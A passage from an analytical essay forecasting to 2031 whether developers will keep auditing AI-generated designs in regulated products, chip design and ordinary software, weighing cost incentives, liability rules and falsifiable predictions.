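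The first two forecasts also conflict less than they seem. Makers ran most of the voluntary checks for their own use, while the failures mostly involved assurance that someone else wanted. A developer could easily keep its automatic checks and stop letting outsiders see them. The three forecasts below cover the period to the end of 2031.

### Regulated products

Developers will probably keep an auditable pipeline where an independent authority must approve a design and the same rule covers every competitor. Without approval, the battery company would lose all of its $100 million in revenue, so even a pipeline that cost it $15 million would be worth keeping. Machine-checked evidence will likely replace some of the human reading in the pipeline, as happened when MTU and Airbus adopted CompCert.

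The greater danger is that the checks weaken while the paperwork stays the same. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) describes "tremendous financial pressure" on Boeing to compete with Airbus's A320neo, which led to extensive efforts to cut costs and keep the 737 MAX on schedule. Its staff also blamed the regulator for grossly insufficient oversight. A mandate prevents a company from dropping the pipeline, but the company still gains if the regulator requires less.

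This forecast would be wrong if an authority approved products in its highest risk class on test results alone, even though neither it nor an independent checker could trace the design process, and several manufacturers then switched to such processes. One exceptional approval wouldn't disprove it. The prediction about weaker checks would be wrong if authorities and outside auditors rejected AI-generated designs as often as other designs with similar faults, and strict auditors didn't lose business to lenient ones.

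### Chips

Makers of digital chips will probably keep running equivalence checks on circuits that AI systems have optimised, even if no rule requires it. They pay for a respin themselves, so *f* is close to 1 for that part of the harm. They have already passed up savings of about 2% that they couldn't verify, but they might not refuse a gain of 10% or more. In that case they would first look for a way to get hints for the checker from the AI system, and some would ship with weaker tests until they found one.

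AI design developers are much less likely to insist on circuits that people can understand, or to let customers repeat the checks. For antennas and other structures where equivalence checking doesn't apply, they will probably have to rely on simulation and measurement.

If several large chip makers stopped checking AI-optimised logic in high-volume products to gain 2% or 3%, that would show they value the check less than this forecast assumes. Refusing a reliable 15% gain for years because nobody could verify it would show they value the check more. To tell, outsiders would need to know what the optimiser could have achieved if its output didn't have to be verifiable, which companies rarely publish.

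### Unregulated software

Developers of ordinary software will probably give up human review of most AI-written changes, but keep compilers, tests and other automatic checks that slow their products by no more than about 2%. Few will offer a proof or a complete record of the design unless a large customer demands it. Review had already declined at the company that He and colleagues studied, and a faster rival would make review harder to restore. Proofs should spread in small components with clear specifications, especially where a proof lets engineers make the code faster.

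The forecast would be wrong if the developers of many widely used products accepted a slowdown of 5% or more, or regularly delayed releases, to let outsiders check how AI had designed those products, with no rule or contract requiring it. It would also be wrong if developers began to remove low-overhead automatic checks because they limited the AI systems. A few companies advertising auditability wouldn't settle the question, since they might be serving the minority of customers who want it.

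The EU's new product liability rules will provide a useful test from December 2026, because they raise *f* for software that injures consumers or damages their property. Researchers could compare the design records of developers who sell to European consumers with those of similar developers who don't, and check whether an outsider can use them. If the first group still kept no better records than the second after several years and some successful claims, then either *f* had hardly risen in practice or liability matters less to these developers than the rule assumes.
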